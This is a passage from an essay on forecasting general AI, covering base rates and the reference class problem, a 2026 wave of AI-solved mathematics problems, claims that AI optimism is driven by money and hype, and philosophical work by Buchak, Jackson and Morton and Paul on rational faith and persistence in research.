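Davidson asks readers to imagine someone isolated since 1956. Once a year she hears how much research people have done, how much computing they have used, and that there is still no general AI, but nothing about what the programs can do. If she bases her estimate on the number of calendar years, she gives a 2.6% probability of general AI in the next decade, whether the best program of 2026 can barely play noughts and crosses or can solve famous problems in mathematics.

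Ignoring so much is reasonable only as a first step. Davidson pointed out that nobody would use this method to forecast the release of the next iPhone once Apple had announced the date. He meant his figure as a starting point that forecasters would adjust based on what AI systems have achieved and how fast they are improving.

To adjust the prior, you have to judge how much more likely the evidence is if general AI will arrive within ten years than if it won't. Suppose you think systems as capable as those of 2026 are 20 times more likely in the first case. The prior of 2.6% means odds of about 1 to 37. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 37, or a probability of 35%. Starting from Laplace's 12% would give 74%, and starting from the 0.9% in the last row of the table would give 16%.

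The factor of 20 is invented, and someone who thinks current methods are a dead end would choose a much smaller one. But the exercise shows that a base rate can still matter when there is plenty of other evidence. Two people who agree about what today's systems imply can end up at 16% and 74% because they started from different base rates. A forecaster who never states her starting point may not notice that the disagreement comes from there rather than from the evidence.

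### Does general AI have a reference class?

Every event belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. A 60-year-old man may both smoke and run marathons, and smokers die younger than marathon runners. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A life insurer can choose between classes by checking which groupings best predicted thousands of earlier deaths, but a forecaster of general AI can't run a similar check because general AI has never arrived before.

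The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in 2024 about estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but their argument applies just as well to the arrival of general AI. No past event resembles general AI's arrival closely enough, so the forecaster has to choose a reference class by intuition. The resulting number then looks more objective than the intuition it is based on.

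Reviewers of Davidson's report illustrated the difficulty by suggesting other classes. One was ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, most of which people have never achieved. Another was the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, which was about a century for the computer, from Babbage to Turing, and more than two thousand years for flight. A forecaster could also use earlier predictions about AI, many of which failed. Davidson responded by weighting several classes by relevance. This protects against one bad choice, but the forecaster still picks the classes and the weights, and Davidson called those judgements highly subjective.

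The usual reply is that people have to act anyway. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $50 billion if general AI arrived by 2036 and would otherwise be useless. The preparations are worth buying if the probability is above 2%. A minister who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to buy them, and if she doesn't buy them, she is acting as if the probability were below 2%.

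That is right, but it doesn't make the forecaster's number more accurate. The minister's choice commits her only to a probability above or below 2%, and Davidson's range of 1% to 18% includes values on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a point about her decision, because the base rate gives no clear answer. If the preparations cost $25 billion, the threshold would be 50%, above the whole range, so she would need strong evidence about AI itself before spending the money. A very rough number can be enough for some decisions, but people can tell which ones only by writing the number down.

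### How a base rate broke

Mathematics is one of the few fields where we can test how well a base rate holds up, because people record when problems are posed and solved. Davidson took his figure of 1/170 from the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and worked out how long they had stayed open (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The data fitted a constant rate, with half of the conjectures resolved after 117 years, which gives each open conjecture about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in a given year.

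As Bergal notes, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make this figure look too high. Especially hard problems may also become famous for being hard, which would make it look too low. Still, the figure was the best-measured of Davidson's four rates.

At 0.6% a year, mathematicians would resolve about 0.3 of any 100 such problems in six months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a whole year. The 0.6% rate comes from a different list of problems, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold gap.

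A count of solved problems can mislead without the number attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives that number for the results OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and got nowhere on about nine in ten. It produced results on 372 and completely solved 63% of those, or about 234. At the old rate, 4,000 problems would have yielded about 24 complete solutions a year, so OpenAI published roughly ten years' worth in one day.

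The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how wrong the pure outside view could be about a single problem. In early November 2026, after 167 years of failure, Laplace's rule gave a 0.6% chance of a proof within the next year, and an even chance only by about 2194. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it that month. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Their estimate was nine years off but far closer than the rule's, presumably because they knew about AI's progress on other problems.

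The old rate measured what human mathematicians could do in a year. It was a good guide as long as they did the work, but it couldn't be used to predict that AI was about to start doing it. General AI could likewise arrive much sooner than a base rate suggests if AI systems take over enough of the research. But the hundredfold jump came in a field where computers can check the answers, so it is poor evidence for a jump of that size elsewhere.

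A defender of base rates can answer that the mistake was to measure trials in years. If a trial is a fixed amount of effort, AI may have fit centuries of trials into a few months, while the chance of success per trial stayed about the same. Davidson's versions based on research and computing follow this idea, and they look better after 2026 than the calendar-based version. But to use them, a forecaster has to estimate how much research will be done in the next ten years, including by AI systems, and that requires the details about AI that she had hoped to leave until later.

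## The case that optimism comes from money and community

Many people who know those details work for AI companies, which can raise money more easily when investors believe general AI is close. Some critics argue that the field's confidence comes mostly from money and shared belief, and little from evidence.

A lot of money is at stake. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Maréchal (2026) writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the industry was about to create general AI or something beyond it.

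Money can shape even the definition of general AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is useful in a contract because accountants can check it, but a company might meet it by selling a very popular chatbot.

### The comparison with conspiracy theories

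In the MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) lists three ingredients of a conspiracy theory: enough flexibility to survive when things don't go as planned, the promise of a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and the offer of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks belief in general AI has just about all of them, though he also writes that it isn't exactly a conspiracy theory and that many believers have achieved remarkable things.

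Heaven cites the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, as evidence that the belief is flexible. The model disappointed many enthusiasts, but they moved back their predicted dates for general AI instead of doubting that it was attainable. Heaven also describes People Unlimited, a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. Jeremy Cohen, who studied them, reports that when members died, the others decided that every death was a suicide.

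These reactions are less alike than they seem, because the group in Arizona kept its belief unchanged, whereas the enthusiasts revised their forecasts in the direction the evidence pointed, as a reasonable person would. Moving a date back is suspicious only if the move was predictable. Suppose you think general AI has a 0.4 probability of arriving by 2030, and that next year's systems are equally likely to raise your estimate to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. The average of those two is 0.4, which matches your current estimate, as it should. If you already know that you will lower your estimate next year, you should lower it now. An honest forecaster's dates should therefore sometimes move earlier, and Hassabis's did in 2026.

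Heaven also reports a remark that fits the suspicious pattern exactly. A senior executive at an AI company said that general AI always needs to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm, if it were further off, and there would be no point if it were closer. A date chosen this way reflects the job market and gives no information about AI.

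The comparison is weaker on hidden truths. Heaven complains that researchers talk as if they know something he doesn't, and that nobody has ever been able to tell him what it is. But some reasons for expecting general AI were already public, though they may be bad ones. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in 2020, and METR published its time horizons months before Heaven's essay.

Heaven suggested to David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who expects general AI in about five years, that his belief was an article of faith. Krueger thought the article of faith was instead the idea that general AI won't happen. He also expects superhuman AI to kill everybody and wants people to stop building it, so he isn't looking to it for salvation.

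### How promises attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how a promise affects people before anyone knows whether it will come true. Nerlich (2017) quotes an influential article in the field that calls expectations "performative" because they attract interest in the present. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. For example, a laboratory might promise a machine that can read. A funder pays for it and writes the promise into the contract, and a rival government starts its own programme for fear of falling behind. Soon hundreds of people are obliged to build such a machine.

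Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. They interpreted the answers using a pattern called the certainty trough, in which people who use research results without producing them are the most confident. Researchers are less certain because they see what goes wrong in the laboratory, and outsiders and competitors are also uncertain. The same scientist can voice doubts in private as a researcher and make firm promises in public as an entrepreneur. Entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the technology works. If it fails, the losses usually fall on investors, patients and public policymakers.

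This explains how people can be more confident than the evidence warrants, but it doesn't show which promises are false. Brown and Michael deliberately study how people use ideas about the future rather than what will happen.

A promise may come true because people believed it. Hudson's *Sociology of Expectations* gives the example of a 1945 essay by the engineer Vannevar Bush, which looks like a prediction of the internet partly because it inspired the people who built the internet's infrastructure. Such a forecast can be accurate. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of success with funding and a 5% chance without it. An expert who announces 30% attracts the funding and one who announces 5% deters it, so both are right. An expert who announces 80% also attracts the funding but is wrong, because the chance is still only 30%.

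The progress that money can buy depends on the problem. Kings paid alchemists for centuries and got no gold, but companies that paid for larger neural networks got better ones, as the scaling laws had given them reason to expect.

### Insiders on exaggeration

Some researchers have admitted that they exaggerated to get money. In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that when funding was hard to get, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that the latest fad would end in great disappointment, as had happened before.

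By 1984 money was plentiful, thanks to a boom in programs that imitated specialists' decisions, and some researchers were uneasy about that as well. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion from that year's conference of the American AI society. Drew McDermott of Yale sketched a worst case in which American and Japanese government projects failed within five years, every start-up went under, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI winter". Muehlhauser traces the term to this panel, though McDermott evidently got it from someone else. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely, but one arrived within a few years.

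Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the panel that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered, apparently sincerely, that the problems were fun, that he wanted to work on them, and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. He hadn't, and he now doubted he could do it in fifty.

The panel did not agree that hype was the danger. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon said that the people who might pay for AI systems were usually cautious, and that he often described a grander role for the system than they had in mind. He doubted that disappointed customers would give up on AI as long as some of the systems helped them.

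Testimony like Winston's and Schank's deserves weight because it made the speakers and their field look bad. But the hype of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial products. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, yet a search that Muehlhauser describes found only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992. If money reliably produced belief in general AI, there should have been more forecasts, although the search surely missed some.

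Some people also believed in general AI before there was money in it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told Heaven that talking about general AI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes in 2010. Money can't explain why Legg believed in general AI then, though it may help explain why so many people agree with him now.

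### Warnings as advertising

People who fear general AI may have added to the enthusiasm too. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that by announcing that language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar charge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supplied some evidence for it in 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks general AI will probably kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it.

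Critics disagree about how deliberate this is. Notes from the Circus' *The AI Trade is a Psyop* describes a marketing campaign by the leading companies and their investors to support share prices. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* also calls the fear convenient for the industry, but grants that there are plenty of true believers. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the technology companies have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

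Marcus may well be right about the effect of the warnings, but a warning can be profitable and still be correct. His argument that general AI is not close relies on a list of weaknesses he drew up in the summer of 2025, and parts of it are out of date. He struggled to find any domain in which language models acted without human intervention, and he saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. AI agents now finish day-long software projects alone, and AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations. His claim that the models rarely update their beliefs in a lasting way holds up better. He also thought it absurd to expect solutions to every problem on the list within 24 to 36 months, a period that runs until the summer of 2028.

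### How much a motive matters

Suppose your credence that general AI will arrive within five years is 0.3, and the head of an AI company announces that it will. He has so much to gain that he would say this with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. Your new credence is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

An expert with nothing to gain might say it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so her announcement would raise your credence from 0.3 to 0.63. The executive's motive makes his statement almost useless as evidence, but hearing it doesn't lower your credence below 0.3 unless he is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

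Shared belief weakens testimony in a similar way. If ten experts reach the same view independently, and each one's opinion doubles the odds, they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double. Heaven notes that many engineers at the top AI companies grew up reading Yudkowsky, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. It still counts for something, because they have also seen a great deal of evidence that didn't come from Yudkowsky.

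Some evidence hardly depends on anyone's honesty. A proof that a computer has checked is correct no matter who paid for it, and outsiders can test any public model. But companies choose which results to publish, so a list of successes can mislead even if every item is genuine.

Sceptics have motives too. Marcus traces one of his objections to his own analysis from 1998, so he has a reputation to protect. Notes from the Circus asks readers for paid subscriptions and had already published an essay called *Why I'm Betting Against the AGI Hype*. Academics, who made up most of the AAAI survey's respondents, stand to lose influence if general AI mainly requires computing power that only companies can afford. Brown and Michael point out more generally that doubts about a new technology also help to block it. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both the claim that general AI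 is coming soon and its denial.

### The people who bet early

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews replies to the sceptics as a former sceptic. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He then wrote an article worrying that AI was distracting them from global poverty and animal welfare. The people he met there included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who later shaped the personality of its model Claude. They bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important, and Matthews now thinks it is extremely obvious that they were right and he was wrong. He blames his mistake on a dislike of futurism and on trusting that mainstream institutions would have noticed anything so big.

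This is good evidence that some of the confidence came before the rewards, but weaker evidence that the same people are right about general AI now. Matthews credits them with seeing how important AI would be, not with predicting when general AI will arrive. He also remembers the people who became prominent, while a fair count would include everyone who made a similar bet on a technology that failed. He links to a critique of the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation turned out badly. He also discloses that he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has backed AI safety research for years.

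### Telling salesmanship from error

An optimist may be selling something, sincerely mistaken, or justifiably confident. Each explanation leads one to expect different evidence:

| Evidence | Salesmanship | Sincere error | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | More doubtful than public ones | Match public ones | Match public ones |
| Own money and career | Protected in case the forecast fails | Staked on the forecast | Staked on the forecast |
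| Predicted dates | Stay conveniently close | Mostly slip later | Move both ways |
| Short-term forecasts | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Well calibrated |

Private statements and personal sacrifices can show that people are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, as Schank was. Only a record of forecasts with known outcomes can show whether their confidence is justified, and the record must include many forecasts because a single one could be right by luck.

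The executive's remark about Jane Street is evidence of salesmanship, at least at one company. Outsiders would need internal messages to find out how common such salesmanship is, and they usually see those only after a leak or a lawsuit. Forecasts are easier to check. By Todd's count, company leaders have recently been only slightly too optimistic about AI. One would expect a larger error if they chose their forecasts mainly to impress investors.

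## Faith as a commitment to act before all the evidence is in

A record of accurate forecasts takes years to build, and people have to choose their work before they have one. Those who committed their careers to AI in 2015 had much weaker evidence than anybody has now. Lara Buchak argues that such a commitment can be rational, and she specifies the conditions fairly exactly.

### What faith adds to a credence

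People often describe faith as going beyond the evidence. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, rejects three interpretations of this. On the first, a person with faith is more confident than she thinks the evidence warrants. She would then have to think something like "this is 60% likely, and I am 90% sure of it", which hardly anyone can do knowingly. On the second, she keeps her real credence but acts as if she were certain. Someone with faith in God should then stake a million dollars to win a penny on God's existence, and Buchak doubts that any religious ethics would require that. On the third, she makes up her mind before looking at any evidence and interprets everything in that light. But acts of faith feel risky, and they would not if she were already certain.

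Buchak's own answer depends on whether a person looks for further evidence before acting. Ann and Erin each have a secret, and each has a credence of 0.9 that Dan would keep it. Ann tells him. Erin first asks somebody else whether Dan is trustworthy, hears that he is, and then tells him. Both started with the same credence and both told Dan, but only Ann acted on faith.

Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, gives a definition in three parts. A person performs an act of faith in a claim if:

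1. the act is a risk on the claim, so that she prefers it to some alternative if the claim is true and prefers the alternative if the claim is false;
2. she chooses to act before examining more evidence, instead of putting off the decision until she has examined it;
3. she would carry on even if she received some evidence against the claim.

She must also care about the claim, want it to be true, and not already be certain of it. Her faith is stronger if she will take bigger risks on the claim, or stick with it through stronger counter-evidence.

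Faith doesn't require a person to avoid evidence altogether. Buchak's *Rational Faith and Justified Belief* gives the example of a theologian who keeps studying God's existence but does not make her commitment to a Christian life depend on the results. Similarly, an AI researcher can read all the results from her project to improve the design, as long as she doesn't use them to decide whether to stay. Her credence still rises and falls with the results, as anyone's would, but her course of action stays the same.

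### Why free evidence is normally worth having

It is not obvious that this could ever be sensible. The standard theory of rational choice tells people to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number for how much you value an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

EU = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

In 1967, the mathematician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before you decide never lowers your expected utility, and raises it if some possible result would make you choose differently. Once you have seen the result, you can still do whatever you were going to do anyway. You switch only if the result makes another act look better, so on average switching helps you. In a particular case, though, a misleading result may lead you to abandon the right choice.

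For someone who maximises expected utility, refusing free evidence is harmless at best. She has a reason to refuse evidence only if waiting for it would leave her worse off. Buchak also defends a broader theory, on which a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes and can sometimes have reason to refuse even free evidence.

### Mary, Andy and Bob

Mary is starting a business and has to choose a partner. She has known Andy for years and thinks he is honest, but he is under investigation for fraud and the report is due soon. Choosing Andy would be worth 9 units of utility to her if he is honest and −1 if he isn't. Choosing Bob, the safe option, would be worth 7 either way. Mary's credence that Andy is innocent is 0.9. She thinks there is a 12% chance that the report will find him guilty, which would lower her credence to 0.83.

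| | Cleared and innocent (0.80) | Cleared but guilty (0.08) | Found guilty but innocent (0.10) | Found guilty and guilty (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Andy now | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Choose Bob | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, and choose Bob if the report goes against Andy | 9 | −1 | 7 | 7 |

If Mary maximises expected utility, Andy is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 to her now, and he would still be worth about 7.3 after a guilty verdict. The report can't change her decision, so she neither gains nor loses by ignoring it.

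Now make her moderately averse to risk. Buchak's formula starts from the worst payoff and adds each improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *u*₁ is the worst payoff, *u*₂ the next worst, and so on, and *p*₂ is the probability of getting *u*₂ or better, then the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

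If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak gives Mary *r*(*p*) = *p*², which shrinks the weight of every improvement that isn't certain. Her options are then worth:

- Andy now: −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1
- Bob: 7
- waiting: −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.8² × 2 ≈ 7.05

Mary does best to choose Andy without reading the report, even though it is free. If the report found him guilty, choosing Andy would be worth only about 5.9 to her, so she would switch to Bob, and she can see in advance that this would probably be a mistake. There is a 10% chance that a wrong verdict would make her give up a good partner and only a 2% chance that a correct one would save her from a bad partner.

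With these weights, Mary prefers Andy to Bob only while her credence is above about 0.894, so her credence in the example is only just high enough. The example also depends on the report being fallible. If the investigators never made mistakes, waiting would be worth 7 + 0.9² × 2 ≈ 8.6, and she should wait. If they were so careless that she would ignore their verdict, waiting would do her no harm. Her faith makes a difference only when counter-evidence would change her mind without being conclusive.

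Buchak draws three general conditions from such cases: the person must already be fairly confident, the counter-evidence she might receive must be inconclusive, and she must either lose something by waiting or be averse to risk. Already having a lot of evidence helps, because one more report then can't change her confidence much. Buchak gives no minimum credence, since the confidence required depends on the stakes.

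### A research long shot

Few researchers are as sure of their ambitious ideas as Mary is of Andy. Suppose a researcher has an unusual design for general AI and a credence of 0.1 that it will work. Success would be worth 100 to her and failure 0, while a safe project would be worth 7. The unusual design has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so if she had to choose today, she should pursue it.

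But she could run a pilot study first. It has a 20% chance of going well, which would raise her credence to 0.3, and otherwise her credence will fall to 0.05. After a good pilot the long shot is worth 30, and she goes ahead. After a bad one it is worth 5, and she takes the safe project. If the delay would reduce the prize by *c*, perhaps because a rival might publish first, then waiting is worth

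0.2 × 0.3 × (100 − *c*) + 0.8 × 7 = 11.6 − 0.06*c*

This is more than 10 unless *c* is above about 26.7. She should therefore skip the pilot only if delay would lose her over a quarter of the prize. That can happen in a close race, but a few months' delay usually loses much less.

Risk aversion doesn't help her case either. With Mary's weights, the long shot is worth 0.1² × 100 = 1, so she refuses it. She would even refuse a free pilot study, because a good result would lead her to take a gamble that still fails 70% of the time. Waiting for the pilot is therefore worth only 0.86² × 7 + 0.06² × 93 ≈ 5.5, compared with 7 for committing to the safe project now. The risk aversion that gave Mary a reason for faith in Andy gives the researcher a reason to stick with the safe project. Someone who enjoyed risk might take the long shot whatever the pilot showed, and Buchak's theory permits that attitude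 too.

So Buchak's argument mainly supports people who are already confident. McCarthy was confident that general AI is possible, and no failed project could have shown otherwise, so his case meets two of her conditions. But a researcher who joins a project takes a risk on a particular method, and evidence about a method is often cheaper to get and more informative. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, measured how small networks improved with size before OpenAI paid for a much larger one. This was a pilot study, and the arithmetic above suggests that running one first is usually the right policy.

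### Choices that won't wait

In his essay *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James was interested in decisions that leave no time for a pilot. In a passage reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, he calls a choice between two hypotheses genuine if it is living, forced and momentous. A choice is living if both hypotheses are real possibilities for the person choosing, which James measured by her willingness to act on them. According to Princeton University's course notes, also titled *The Will to Believe*, a choice is forced if declining to choose amounts to choosing one side, and momentous if a great deal depends on it, especially if the chance won't come again.

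Suppose, for example, that our researcher can join the long shot only by accepting a job offer that expires on Friday. If she runs the pilot first, she loses the job. Waiting is then worth 7, the same as the safe project, so she should accept at once.

James went further, holding that when the intellect can't settle a genuine option, a person may let her hopes decide what she believes. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Buchak agrees with James about acting before all the evidence is in, but is closer to Clifford about credence. Friday's deadline can give the researcher a good reason to take the job, but not to raise her credence from 0.1 to 0.5.

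However, confidence sometimes helps bring about what a person is confident of. Jackson, in *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, adapts an example from James in which a lost hiker must decide whether to jump a wide crevice. Believing that she will make it may help her jump further. But Jackson points out that she should jump whether or not she believes this, because it is her only chance of survival. In research, confidence may attract funding, but it won't make a bad design work.

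### From belief to faith to hope

The deadline explains why someone might start a project that is unlikely to succeed, but not why she should continue when the results are poor. Jackson argues that belief, faith and hope can all make it rational to act as if a claim were true. Belief needs strong evidence but no desire for the claim to be true. Faith needs a moderate amount of both, and hope needs a strong desire but only some chance that the claim is true. A person whose evidence gets worse can therefore move from belief to faith and then to hope without changing what she does.

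Jackson's main example is a religious believer whose credence in God has dropped to 0.2. She now thinks that God probably doesn't exist, but she may reasonably go on praying and attending church because of how valuable it would be if he did. Unlike Mary, who has to act against her own later preferences to stay with Andy, the believer still thinks that continuing is the best choice. Our researcher is in the same position as the believer as long as her credence stays above 0.07, the point at which the long shot is worth no more than the safe project.

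Jackson's general rule is that acting on the hope that a claim is true is more likely to be rational the more probable the claim is, the more there is to gain if it is true, and the less there is to lose if it is false. It would be foolish to cross ice that might not hold just to shorten a walk, but you might reasonably cross it to reach a trapped child.

The same account covers people who lose their enthusiasm for a project while they still have evidence in its favor. A graduate student who is no longer excited by her thesis may still believe that it will succeed and be worth having, and this belief can keep her working on it.

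### How much bad news may a committed person resist?

Buchak and Jackson let credences change freely and ask how a person should act on them. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that a commitment may also affect, within limits, how she responds to evidence. Anyone who tries something hard will have setbacks, and setbacks are evidence. Most successful novelists first received many rejections, but so did far more people who never succeeded. A novelist will need a lot of luck to finish anything difficult if she quits whenever another career looks slightly better, but she is deluding herself if she learns nothing from rejections.

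Morton and Paul's solution relies on the idea that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. People differ in how much evidence they need before they change their minds, and often no principle of reasoning fixes the right amount. Morton and Paul argue that a person may use whichever standard within the reasonable range helps her persevere. Once she has committed to a goal, she can therefore require stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her estimate of her chance of success. She must still base that estimate on evidence, not on the usefulness of optimism.

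Suppose the researcher's pilot goes badly, and reasonable people could read the result as leaving anything from a 3% to an 8% chance of success. An observer might settle on 5% and advise her to stop. Her commitment permits her to settle on 8% and continue, because at that figure the long shot is worth 8 and the safe project 7. But if nobody could reasonably go above 4%, her commitment does not entitle her to a higher figure.

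They add that the right standard depends on a person's circumstances. Someone in poverty may do better to respond quickly to bad news, because she can't risk wasting years. By the same reasoning, a professor with a permanent job can safely be more stubborn than a researcher on a two-year contract.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that if doing something is up to you, you shouldn't use statistics about other people to predict whether you will do it. In his view, someone who has sincerely decided to run a marathon should believe she will run it, even if many people who decide this never do. Morton and Paul reply that with hard projects, a person usually doesn't know whether success is up to her. This is especially true of building general AI, since a method that can't work will fail no matter how much effort goes into it.

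*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that their own view makes it hard to reconcile a person's reasoning before she commits with her reasoning afterwards. The same failed experiment would count more against the project the day before she joined than the day after.

Morton and Paul can answer that both readings were reasonable all along. But she should still decide whether to join using the standard she had before committing, because otherwise the commitment would help justify itself.

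### Objections to closing the question

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2022), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, deny that faith requires people to stop looking at evidence that might change their course. A husband can have faith that his wife isn't cheating, and be committed to the marriage, while remaining willing to open an envelope that would settle the question. If he opens it and finds she has been faithful, the evidence vindicates his faith. Buchak can reply that someone like Mary does slightly better, by her own standards, if she rules out switching in advance. But this shows only that ruling out switching is sometimes better, not that faith always requires it. For most research, where checking takes little effort, a commitment that stays open to new evidence looks better.

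They also point out that tiredness, boredom and loss of desire test a person's faith, as bad evidence does. A definition that mentions only counter-evidence leaves out the other three. A researcher is at least as likely to give up during a dull year as after a bad result.

Another worry is that many people with faith have no definite credences. McCarthy, who declined to put a probability on any date, would be an example. Defenders of credences usually answer that the numbers are an idealised model of a person's attitudes and needn't be in the person's mind. That seems fair, but then a verdict that depends on the difference between 7.1 and 7.05 means little for any real decision.

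Morton and Paul have two objections of their own. People starting a long project often can't foresee what they will have to sacrifice or which opportunities they will miss, so they can't include these in the initial calculation. And a person who avoids evidence about her abilities won't learn how to improve. Buchak's distinction between using evidence to decide how to proceed and using it to decide whether to proceed partly answers the second objection. In AI research the distinction is hard to maintain, because a failed training run that shows what to fix may also show that the method is hopeless.

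The most basic objection is that people should never refuse free evidence. After reading the report, Mary would know everything she knew before plus its verdict, so it seems odd to let her earlier self decide. Buchak replies that neither point of view is neutral, since the earlier Mary makes the better choice if the verdict is wrong and the later Mary does if it is right. She regards either choice as permissible, and adds that if aversion to risk is irrational, commitment still protects risk-averse people from some of its effects. But for anyone who rejects her risk weights, the only positive reason left to act before looking is that delay would do harm.

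### When to give up

Buchak's best argument for holding on is that someone who works on a project for years will probably meet misleading evidence along the way, even if the project is going to succeed. If she always acts on her current credence, she may quit a project that would have worked. Minsky and Papert's proof, for example, turned away many people who might have worked on neural networks. But holding on can also be a mistake, as it was for the alchemists.

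Buchak expects that if a claim is true and evidence arrives fairly regularly, faith in it will matter most in the middle of a project. Early on, a person's credence changes too easily for commitment to be wise, and later she has enough evidence that a setback no longer tempts her to quit. A researcher who has needed faith for twenty years and is no closer to that later stage should take this as a bad sign.

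People sometimes protect a commitment by adding a penalty for breaking it, as couples do with public vows. If the penalty for leaving Andy after a guilty verdict were just over 1 unit, Mary would stay. It would also make it harder for her to leave a partner who really was a fraud.

Buchak thinks that Mary should break the commitment if she finds conclusive evidence of Andy's guilt. She may also have reason to break it if she learns something she hadn't expected, or if her original reasons for trusting him collapse. Several pieces of inconclusive evidence can together give her reason to break it too. Suppose Mary starts with a credence of 0.9 that Andy is innocent and receives five independent pieces of evidence, each of which halves the odds of his innocence. Her credence falls to 0.22. If she judges each piece separately, she will never break the commitment, because none of them is conclusive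 on its own.

A researcher can guard against this by writing down at the start what would make her stop, such as a credence below 0.07 or no progress on a particular test within three years. A research community may still want somebody to work on her unlikely method, but she needn't overrate its chances for that reason. If the method fails, she can give up on it and still expect somebody to build general AI another way.

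## Pursuing a research programme without expecting it to succeed

A researcher who gives her method a 5% chance of working doesn't meet Buchak's conditions for rational faith in it, because she isn't confident to begin with. She may still be right to work on it. Several philosophers of science hold that research needs reasons to try an idea, and that these can be good even when the reasons to believe it are poor.

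### Reasons to try

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, which means treating it as true. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote Peter Achinstein, who describes pursuit as involving making an idea precise, applying it to new areas, and drawing out and testing its consequences, but not believing it or even thinking it probable.

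Laudan also proposed that scientists choose what to pursue by how fast each approach is solving problems. Suppose an established approach has solved 100 problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved five and solves four more each year. A scientist can accept the established approach and reasonably spend her time on the new one. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised this rule using the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. One difficulty is that a brand-new approach has no rate of progress, so the rule gives no reason to start it.

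Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh costs against benefits, an idea they take from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who complained of a flood of hypotheses that each take time, energy and money to test. On this view, an idea that takes few resources to test can deserve attention before one that takes more, even if it is less likely to succeed. The benefits include what researchers would learn from a failure. Physicists argued for the Large Hadron Collider partly by saying they would learn a great deal whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

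AI projects rarely come with such a guarantee. If a program fails to understand stories, the method may be wrong, or the program may need more facts, a faster computer or fewer bugs. People have argued for decades about which it is.

### Kuhn on faith

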